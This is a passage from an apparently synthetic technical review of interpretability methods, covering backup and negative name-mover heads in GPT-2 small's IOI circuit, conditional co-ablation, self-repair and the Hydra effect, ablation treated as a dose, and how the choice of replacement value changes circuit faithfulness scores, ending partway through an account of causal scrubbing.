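| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
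| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but ablating it in the intact model lowers the logit difference by about a ninth of that. L9H6 copies "Mary", yet ablating it raises the logit difference, so a ranking by ordinary ablation puts it third from last. The same anomaly appears in Wang and colleagues' minimality tests, where removing L9H6 from a circuit that already lacked the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

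Suppose an analyst built a 26-head circuit from the 26 highest-scoring heads. Ranking by NIE would include 19 of the 26 heads in the published circuit, leaving out L9H6, four of the backups and both negative heads. Ranking by PIE would include only 14, leaving out L8H6, L11H2, both negative heads and eight of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads. Both rankings would miss L11H2 and the negative heads because a signed ranking puts harmful heads at the bottom. Ranking by absolute value would include those three, but it wouldn't help with a head like L4H11, whose PIE is practically zero.

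These are averages, and results for individual sentences vary a lot. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than its mean.

### Why ablating more heads did less damage

Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few outliers don't explain the gap.

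The explanation lies in the 118 heads outside the circuit. Ablating them alone costs 1.44. Their cross-interaction with the circuit is −2.52, and the total follows:

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68$$

(The last digit is off by one because of rounding.) The outside heads therefore contribute 1.44 towards "Mary" when the circuit is intact, but 1.08 towards "John" when it is ablated.

When all 144 heads take their values from the sentence with unrelated names, nothing about Mary or John reaches the final position, so the model's output should favour neither. The figure of 3.68 is therefore roughly the drop from the normal preference to none. Ablating the circuit alone causes a larger drop, and the model then favours the wrong name. One plausible reason is that "John" occurs twice, so heads that copy names indiscriminately will tend to favour it, but the re-analysis doesn't test this.

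The result makes the faithfulness ratio hard to interpret. The model scores −0.29 without its circuit, and the circuit alone scores 0.61, well below the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported with mean ablation.

### The negative heads matter more than the backups

The measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* suggest that the eight backup heads provide about half of the compensation when the three name movers are ablated, and that heads not labelled as backups provide the rest. Before the ablation, the name movers contributed 2.52 directly towards the correct answer, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. Afterwards, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups' gain of 1.11 and the other heads' gain of 1.17 together replaced most of the 2.52 lost.

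The negative name movers are the most likely cause. They suppress names that earlier heads have begun to copy, so they have less to suppress when the name movers stop copying "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already noticed that both negative heads became less harmful after the ablation. In the re-analysis, L10H7 goes from harming the task by 1.25 to helping it by 0.27.

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) compared the two kinds of compensation by mean-ablating whole groups of heads on eight forms of the prompt. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.30, and ablating the negative heads raised it by 2.27. If the effects were independent, ablating both groups would have raised it by 1.97. The actual rise was 0.14, so the interaction was 1.83. The interaction between name movers and backups was about 1.08.

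Erramilli found the same ordering when predicting the effects of ablations that hadn't been used to fit the model. Separate group effects explained 75% of the variance. Adding a term for the interaction between name movers and backups brought this to 77%, while a term for the interaction between name movers and negative heads brought it to 89%.

This probably explains part of the strange result for L9H6. Ablating it removes some copying of "Mary" but also weakens the suppression that the copying triggers, and the second effect may be larger. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, report that seven of the ten IOI heads they could reach counteract the signal from L9H6 and L9H9 in proportion to its strength.

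### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they guessed which group to remove and then looked again. Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), published in July 2026, turns the second half of that into a procedure. The analyst supplies a primary set $S$, here the three name movers, and the method looks for heads that matter more once $S$ is gone:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits, $z_0$.
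2. Ablate each candidate head $u$ alone and record the change, $D_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
3. Ablate all of $S$ together and save the logits, $z_S$.
4. Ablate each candidate along with $S$ and record the further change, $D_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$.
5. Score the candidate by how much the size of its effect grew:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{size}(D_{u|S}) - \text{size}(D_u)$$

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, which is appropriate because it doesn't affect the probabilities. The score doesn't use the correct answer.

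Each candidate needs two runs, and the intact and primary-ablated models need one each. Testing the 141 heads other than the name movers therefore takes 284 runs over the prompt set. Measuring every pairwise interaction between a candidate and a name mover would take 568.

**Why the intact model may not be enough.** The first of the method's two propositions is that a backup can look identical to a useless head until something breaks. The proof is a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is ablated, let $a_b$ be the backup's activation (1 normally, 0 when ablated), and let the output be

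$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the direction that carries the answer. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to it is zero. Both facts are also true of a head that doesn't appear in the formula. Give the two heads the same activation, and any score built from activations, gradients and single ablations must treat them alike. Set $q = 0$, and the whole answer depends on $a_b$.

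This proves that such a case can exist, but not that real backups are like this. It also covers only information about one head at a time, so it does not apply to a score that compares a candidate with the name movers in the intact model.

**Why one conditional measurement covers every order of interaction.** In the earlier notation for joint effects ($E$) and cross-interactions (xINT), the effect of ablating $u$ after $S$ is $E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S)$. Expand both terms, and every part that doesn't involve $u$ appears twice and cancels. Subtracting the effect of $u$ alone leaves

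$$E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S) - E(\{u\}) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} \text{xINT}(R \cup \{u\})$$

With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairwise, three three-way, and one four-way. CoAx measures their total for every logit without computing any of them separately.

A total can hide individual terms, because those with opposite signs cancel. The score also compares the sizes of two effects, which gives the size of the change only for a perfectly dormant head. A head that switched from harmful to equally helpful would score zero. L11H2 is close to this case, since ablating the name movers changes its effect on the logit difference from −0.36 to +0.24. It has the largest interaction with the name movers of any backup, yet a CoAx-style score on the logit difference alone would be negative.

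### How well CoAx does

*Conditional Co-Ablation* evaluates the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 0.5. CoAx reached 0.941, and the best standard attribution score computed in the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after the ablation gave 0.758, so much of CoAx's advantage comes from subtracting the effect measured before the ablation.

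The ranking also depends on which heads the analyst removes. The experimenters drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change to the output and depth in the network. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

The comparison with 0.665 somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlates with that of the name movers, with no ablation, gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by attention to the correct name gave 0.96, though this requires knowing what a name mover does. Because only 8 of the 141 heads count as correct, a ranking with a high AUC can still have many errors near the top. CoAx's top eight heads include four of the eight documented backups, and its top twenty include about six.

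Joint ablation gives more direct evidence that the backups matter as a group. With zero ablation, the damage to the logit difference was:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects nearly add up within each group. The excess comes from removing both groups at once, and the interaction between them is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$.

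Another experiment ablated the name movers and held the top eight CoAx heads at their values from the intact model, so they couldn't respond to the ablation. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. CoAx had evidently found heads that help compensate for the ablation, including some that aren't on Wang and colleagues' list.

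The result on completeness is less convincing, because a circuit with mostly the wrong heads can still respond much like the full model when the name movers are ablated. Incompleteness here is the gap between those two responses. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.24 after adding CoAx's top eight heads, and 0.50 after adding eight random heads. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the ablation gave the lowest value, 0.18, but only one of them was a documented backup.

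The main limit is that the analyst has to supply the primary set. A partial set can work, since a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but it should contain few unrelated heads. Adding four to the three name movers cut the AUC to 0.74. In an unfamiliar circuit, the analyst would have to choose the set using the kind of single-head ranking that ranks L9H6 142nd.

Outside IOI, there are no documented backup heads to check CoAx against. Across twelve tests on four types of head in GPT-2 small, CoAx scores correlated only weakly with how much repair each head contributed (average rank correlation 0.12). In each of eight other models, CoAx chose more damaging sets of heads than random selection did, but ranking heads by single ablation did better than CoAx in three of them.

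### Three backups that don't back anything up

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how each backup's effect changes when the three name movers are ablated together. If the backups take over the name movers' function, the change should be positive.

| Backup head | Effect with name movers intact | Change once they are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| L10H2 | +0.052 | +0.260 |
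| L10H6 | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| L11H9 | +0.045 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| L10H1 | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H10 | +0.113 | −0.015 |

There is almost no change for L10H1, L9H0 and L10H10, although they are three of the four heads that behave most like name movers. Two heads that behave differently, L11H2 and L10H2, account for about four fifths of the total change. This appears to conflict with CoAx, which recovers the eight documented backups with an AUC of 0.941.

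CoAx sets a head's output to zero by default, while the re-analysis replaces it with the value from a paired sentence with unrelated names. The evidence suggests that this isn't the main reason the results differ. CoAx's AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 with averages, values from other prompts or random noise in place of zeros. Erramilli found a strong interaction between name movers and backups with both zero ablation (1.27) and mean ablation (1.08). The gap between those two figures is smaller than the gap between Erramilli's zero-ablation figure and the 0.72 that *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports for zero ablation, so the choice of prompts may matter more than the replacement value.

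None of this rules out an effect of the ablation method on the three heads in particular. An interaction between groups doesn't show which members produce it, and when CoAx replaced activations with those from other prompts, it used ordinary IOI sentences, which still contain a repeated name.

Three other differences seem more important. An AUC depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Heads that aren't backups grow by about zero on average, so a backup that barely grows can still outrank most of them.

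The two studies also measure different outputs. The re-analysis uses the logit difference, whereas CoAx uses the whole distribution over tokens. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect CoAx measures lies along the difference between the two names. A head's effect could therefore grow a lot by CoAx's measure but hardly at all by the logit difference, for instance if the head raised the logits of both names about equally.

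Which heads get the label also depends on how they are chosen. Wang and colleagues chose heads with a large direct effect after the ablation, while the re-analysis measures the total effect, which includes how later heads respond. L9H0 was chosen for its direct effect, but its total effect is slightly harmful both before and after the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* builds a reference set without ablating the name movers, using attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions. Two of the five dormant heads in that set, L11H1 and L11H6, are not among the eight on the original list.

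So the two results are compatible if "backup" covers both heads that take over when the name movers fail and heads that were already contributing a little. An easy, direct check would be to measure the change in each of the eight heads' effects on the logit difference under zero, mean and resample ablation, using the same prompts.

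## Does a damaged model repair itself?

After researchers ablate the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads make up for most of what is lost. This is an example of self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives an ablation because later components change what they contribute. There are simpler explanations for self-repair than the model detecting damage and responding to it. The later components may have been opposing the ablated one and stop when it's gone, or normalisation may amplify whatever remains. An ablation can also do little damage without any other component responding to it.

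### The Hydra effect and its early explanations

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information.

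The gap came from two changes in later layers. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers.

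Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. The self-repair is then −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. Two very different arrangements produce this number:

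| | Later component, head intact | Sum of the two | Later component, head ablated | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Erasure | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the backup case, the later component takes over the head's work after the head is removed. In the erasure case, the later component was already cancelling most of the head's output, and it stops because that output is gone.

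In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of erasure in L10H7, one of the two negative name movers. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love". This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. It improves the model's predictions there, so it evidently doesn't exist to deal with ablations. On indirect object identification (IOI), the two negative heads supplied 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were ablated.

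When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit. Backup heads attend to it less, and would otherwise raise its logit. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes in attention, so the backups are responding to a signal that is present in the intact model, but it is unclear what the signal is. McDougall and colleagues removed from the backups' input the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary", and most of the backups barely changed.

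### A noisy effect with several causes

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads in several model families, using ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but erratic. Ablating the same head could cause almost no self-repair on one token and, on another, more than enough to offset the head's direct effect, so that the prediction improved.

Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. If $S$ is that factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, a head with nothing else downstream changes the logit by

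$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so normalisation amplifies what is left. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because the 2% amplification adds 0.30. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

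Another part of the self-repair came from a few MLP neurons that erased the head's output and did so less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer often offset a tenth or more of the head's direct effect on its own, but which neurons were involved varied by prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

They also considered a broader idea, that many components each improve a running guess at the answer, and a later component does a job if no earlier one has done it. In support of this, the backup heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to get repaired, which is evidence against the idea.

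### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a single rule explains much of this noise. An ordinary ablation compares only two states of a component, present and absent, so it can't show whether other components respond gradually or switch on. They therefore varied the strength of the signal.

In their main task, four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for 53–57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

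Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement being tested and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Let $m$ be their midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. A dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it takes the midpoint, which doesn't distinguish true from false, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes its partner's value. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ amounts to a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$.

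For example, suppose the activation is 5 on the statement and 1 on its partner, so $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation is a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a full swap. Mean ablation, if the mean is 4, is a dose of +0.5, which leaves half the signal. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives doses near +1 or −1, so it changes almost nothing about half the time and reverses the signal the other half. Some of the variation between prompts that looks like noisy repair could therefore be variation in the dose.

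To measure how a later component responds, they nest one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ on the statement and record the verdict margin, the gap between the average logits of the right and wrong answer words.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and save the later component's activation.
3. Return to the first run, insert the saved activation, and record the margin again.
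4. Subtract the second margin from the first to get the component's contribution, $E(\lambda)$.

The core stays at the same dose in both margins, so its direct damage to the verdict cancels. A positive $E(\lambda)$ means that the later component supports the correct verdict at that dose, and a negative one that it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues find that, for doses between −1 and 1, most of these contributions lie close to a straight line:

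$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}$ is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the core's signal. They call a component with a positive $\gamma$ a relay, because it passes the signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens.

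One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 has an $\text{own}$ of about −0.22 and a $\gamma$ of about −0.73. It lowers the margin by 0.95 in the intact model and by 0.22 when the core is neutral. When the core's signal is reversed, it raises the margin by 0.51. Under a neutral ablation, the neuron's contribution would rise by 0.73, which looks like repair even though the neuron still opposes the correct verdict.

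### How strong the evidence for the law is

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components downstream of the core, mostly single neurons. They call these components directions because each writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction. Sixty-eight had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%, though the two studies used different interventions and measures.

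They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the results at ±0.5. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the responses are smooth but weaker evidence that they are linear, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones and a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

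Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the network. Apart from the IOI test, all of this evidence comes from one task and one answer position.

The IOI test used components that other researchers had chosen. The core was L9H6 and L9H9, the counterweights were the seven heads that counteract them, and there were no relays. L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Among Wang and colleagues' eight backups, L11H2 and L10H2 had the steepest slopes. These two heads also account for most of the change in the re-analysis by Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

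L11H10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the core, the curve became a much steeper straight line. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two negative heads compensate for each other, since L11H10 has less left to suppress when L10H7 has already suppressed a name.

### Released opposition and gradual backup

A straight line with a negative slope doesn't by itself show that self-repair is the release of opposition. Consider three imaginary components whose contributions all rise by 1.0 when the core goes from normal to neutral:

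| | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing opponent | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradual backup | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Switched backup | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

An ordinary ablation would measure the same increase for the switched backup, the gradual backup and the opponent. The half dose distinguishes the switched backup from the other two, and the contribution in the intact model distinguishes the opponent from the gradual backup. The opponent and the gradual backup both have a slope of −1, so they count as counterweights under Ahmad and colleagues' definition.

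This matters for IOI because one of the seven counterweights, L10H0, is a name mover. It supports the correct name in the intact model and supports it more when the other two name movers weaken, so calling it an opponent would be misleading. The dormant backup in the proof from *Conditional Co-Ablation* is also gradual, since its effect grows in proportion to the fall in the primary signal. Its experiments fit a gradual response too, since the backups contributed more as the experimenters removed more of the name movers. With normalisation held fixed, the documented backups still showed about 80% of the growth in their effects.

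The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that many components respond to the core before anyone damages it, and do so roughly in proportion. In the factual task, the neurons they feature oppose the verdict in the intact model. But a proportional response can also be backup in the ordinary sense. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are almost unconnected to the core in normal operation and become active only after an ablation.

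Opposition between layers is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly cancel the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions, and 0 means no overall relationship). GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so it can't explain self-repair on IOI.

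Patrawala and colleagues also scaled the earlier layer's output up and down, and the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost linearly with it. When they removed the earlier output completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which resembles gradual backup more than pure opposition. They caution that this may be a separate mechanism, because removing a whole layer's output puts the network in a state it never normally enters.

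### A small effect with no repair at all

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching and ablation can disagree sharply even when no component responds to any other. Khemais analyses a model in which each component adds its own contribution to a score, and the sign of the score determines the decision. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, whereas ablating it by deleting it from the weights removes only its contribution on the current input.

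Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to the score on the current input and +1 on the other input, and nothing else affects the score. The current score is −1. Patching either component adds 1.5, which brings the score to +0.5 and flips the decision. Deleting either one adds 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the decision unchanged. The remaining component's contribution hasn't changed, so it would be wrong to conclude from the unchanged decision that it had compensated. Deleting both adds 1, the sum of the separate effects.

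On the dose scale, the patch is a dose of −1 and the deletion is a dose of about +0.33, so the deletion moves the component only a third as far. Khemais proves that deleting a direction from a single component's weights has the same effect on the rest of the network as deleting it from that component's activation, so the disagreement isn't caused by editing weights rather than activations.

The "conditional collapse" of the title is a related result about deleting several components. Suppose the correct score is positive for one input and negative for another, and the model gives them +3 and −1. If the deleted components contributed +2 to the first score and −2 to the second, both scores become +1, and the model gets only the second input wrong. In general, both scores collapse to their original average exactly when the deleted contributions sum to zero over the pair and the rest of the model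 does not distinguish the two inputs. An experimenter who tested only inputs whose correct score is positive would find no errors and might mistake this for repair.

Khemais trained small transformers on a synthetic recall task to look for the same disagreement. In one, patching a single MLP layer's output flipped 85% of the answers, while deleting the corresponding directions from its weights left 57% correct. The additive model allows for this result, but later layers in a trained network can also respond to the deletion, so some repair may have occurred. Across 39 ablations, the additive model's predictions were less accurate where interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25.

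### Reading a small ablation effect

If a backup component compensates for an ablation, the small ablation effect understates the ablated component's contribution, and ablating both components together should reveal the backup. If the effect is small because an opposing component stops counteracting the ablated one, it fairly measures the net contribution, and the direct effect overstates the component's importance. In the erasure example above, the head adds 1.0 to the logit, but only 0.3 remains after erasure.

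If normalisation is responsible, the effect should grow when the experimenter holds the normalisation factor at its original value. In Khemais's additive case, the later components' contributions stay the same, and the small effect shows only that the deletion changed the score by less than the margin. Recording the score itself, rather than whether the decision flips, would show this.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by weakening the suspected component in small steps, holding normalisation fixed, and measuring every later component's contribution at each step. An opponent's contribution would start below zero and rise steadily, while a gradual backup's would rise steadily from zero or above. A switched backup's contribution would stay flat and then rise. In the additive case, no later component's contribution would change.

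Ahmad and colleagues have done much of this, but the first dose they tested below the normal value of 1 was 0.5. If a component switched on at 0.9 and then rose steadily, its response would be hard to distinguish from a straight line. It would help to take smaller steps near 1 and to test components whether or not their weights point to recognisable words.

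## How the choice of intervention changes the result

Zero, mean and resample ablation can weaken the same component's signal by very different amounts, as the dose experiments showed. They also leave the rest of the network in different states. A replacement value can remove information that later components use, and it can also pass them false information.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of ablating a component. Deletion removes the component's information about the input, and spoofing puts misleading information in its place. A spoofed value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the values of other components and put the network in a state that did not occur in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model depends on the component's information, so damage from spoofing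 makes the component look more important than it is.

### Five replacement values

| Method | Replacement value | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The behaviour needs the component's output, including any constant part |
| Mean | Average over a reference set | The behaviour needs something that varies across that set |
| Resample | Value on a random input from the task | The behaviour needs the component's value to match the current input |
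| Counterfactual | Value on a matched prompt with the task information changed | The behaviour needs whatever differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | No constant is a good substitute for the component |

Counterfactual ablation is patching from a corrupted prompt. Unlike the other four methods, it preserves some information about the input, because the corrupted prompt shares most of the input's words.

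Suppose a component's value is 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, and the damage is the squared distance between the original value and its replacement. The average damage is 10 for zero ablation, 2 for resampling, and 1 for mean ablation, which replaces every value with 3. All three remove everything the component carries about the input, so the extra damage from zero ablation and resampling is spoofing.

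Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, looks for the constant that minimises the damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. In the example, the optimal constant is the mean because the damage is quadratic. In a real network it may differ from the mean, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

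They compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect and almost nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect. Optimal ablation also ranked components much as counterfactual ablation did (rank correlation 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation), without needing matched prompts.

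This is a good argument for using optimal ablation to measure one component's importance, but it is less clear that the method suits tests of whole circuits. The constant that replaces a component is the same for every input, but it can still favour answers that are common across the task, and it need not be close to the component's normal values. Fitting many constants at once partly trains the circuit being tested.

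Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, defends resampling over zero and mean ablation. When researchers claim that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that its value carries no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that the network ignores the value altogether, since replacing it with enormous numbers would disrupt almost any behaviour. Resampling tests the claim about information directly because it keeps the component's usual spread of values and breaks only their connection to the input, whereas zero and mean ablation also remove the spread.

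The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A resampled value is one that its component normally takes, but it may be inconsistent with the other components' values. The optimal constant is less inconsistent with them, but it may be a value that the component never takes.

### How far faithfulness scores move

A faithfulness test involves several choices besides the replacement value. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* listed six:

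- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations.

The experimenters then changed these choices for the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score, while resampling and ablating at every token position lowered it. Some variants scored above 100% or below 0%. The variant closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablated edges at specific token positions, had a median score well above 100%. The later re-analysis used resampling, which is consistent with its lower score of 61%.

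The result also depends on how scores are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 100%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On the IOI prompts, the second calculation also gave substantially higher scores, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

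A small transformer shows why there may be no single correct score. Researchers compiled it from a program that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", so its mechanism is known. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with identical information, so the edge can be left out. An earlier evaluation rated three discovery algorithms as imperfect because it compared circuits found by resampling with a reference circuit defined by zero ablation. When the experimenters used the same intervention for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

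*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It fine-tunes models so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges, with counterfactual values on every removed edge. On one task, completing the argument names in a Python function's documentation, the selected circuits in three models had accuracies between 0.97 and 1.00 under counterfactual ablation. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

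Guessing would score 0.25, so a score of 0.00 suggests that the mean values pushed the models towards wrong answers, as in spoofing. Circuits from the unmodified models were similarly sensitive to the type of replacement when they left out a comparable share of edges, so fine-tuning alone does not seem to explain the sensitivity. The unmodified models' circuits that still performed well under other replacement methods generally kept most of the model.

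Some results change little with the choice of intervention. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to study circuits for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, then repeated the main experiments with mean ablation. The accuracy losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of neurons, depending on how they found the circuit. Their main conclusions held under both ablations, although some neuron circuits in the Llama models looked noticeably less important under mean ablation.

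The results most likely differ because the studies ablated different amounts of the model. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit and left most of the model intact. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, which may be more than 90% of the edges, so many more errors from the replacement values can accumulate. Senthil Kumar also suspects that sensitivity to the replacement value grows with the number of ablated edges. The two studies differ in other ways too, but one could check this explanation directly by ablating increasingly large parts of a single model with several replacement values.

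### Causal scrubbing

Most faithfulness tests check only whether a set of components is enough to reproduce the model's behavior. Causal scrubbing also tests what each component supposedly computes. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a simple diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The procedure then resamples everything the hypothesis treats as interchangeable or irrelevant, in a single run.

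Redwood Research illustrate it with a network that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D reports whether either check passed. The third number and a further part, C, are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go as follows:

1. D's answer is "yes", so pick another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
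2. On that input, A's check passes and B's fails. Take A's value from an input whose first number is 8 or anything else above 3, with the other two numbers random.
3. Take B's value from an input whose second number is 3 or less, again with the others random.
4. Take C's value from a random input.
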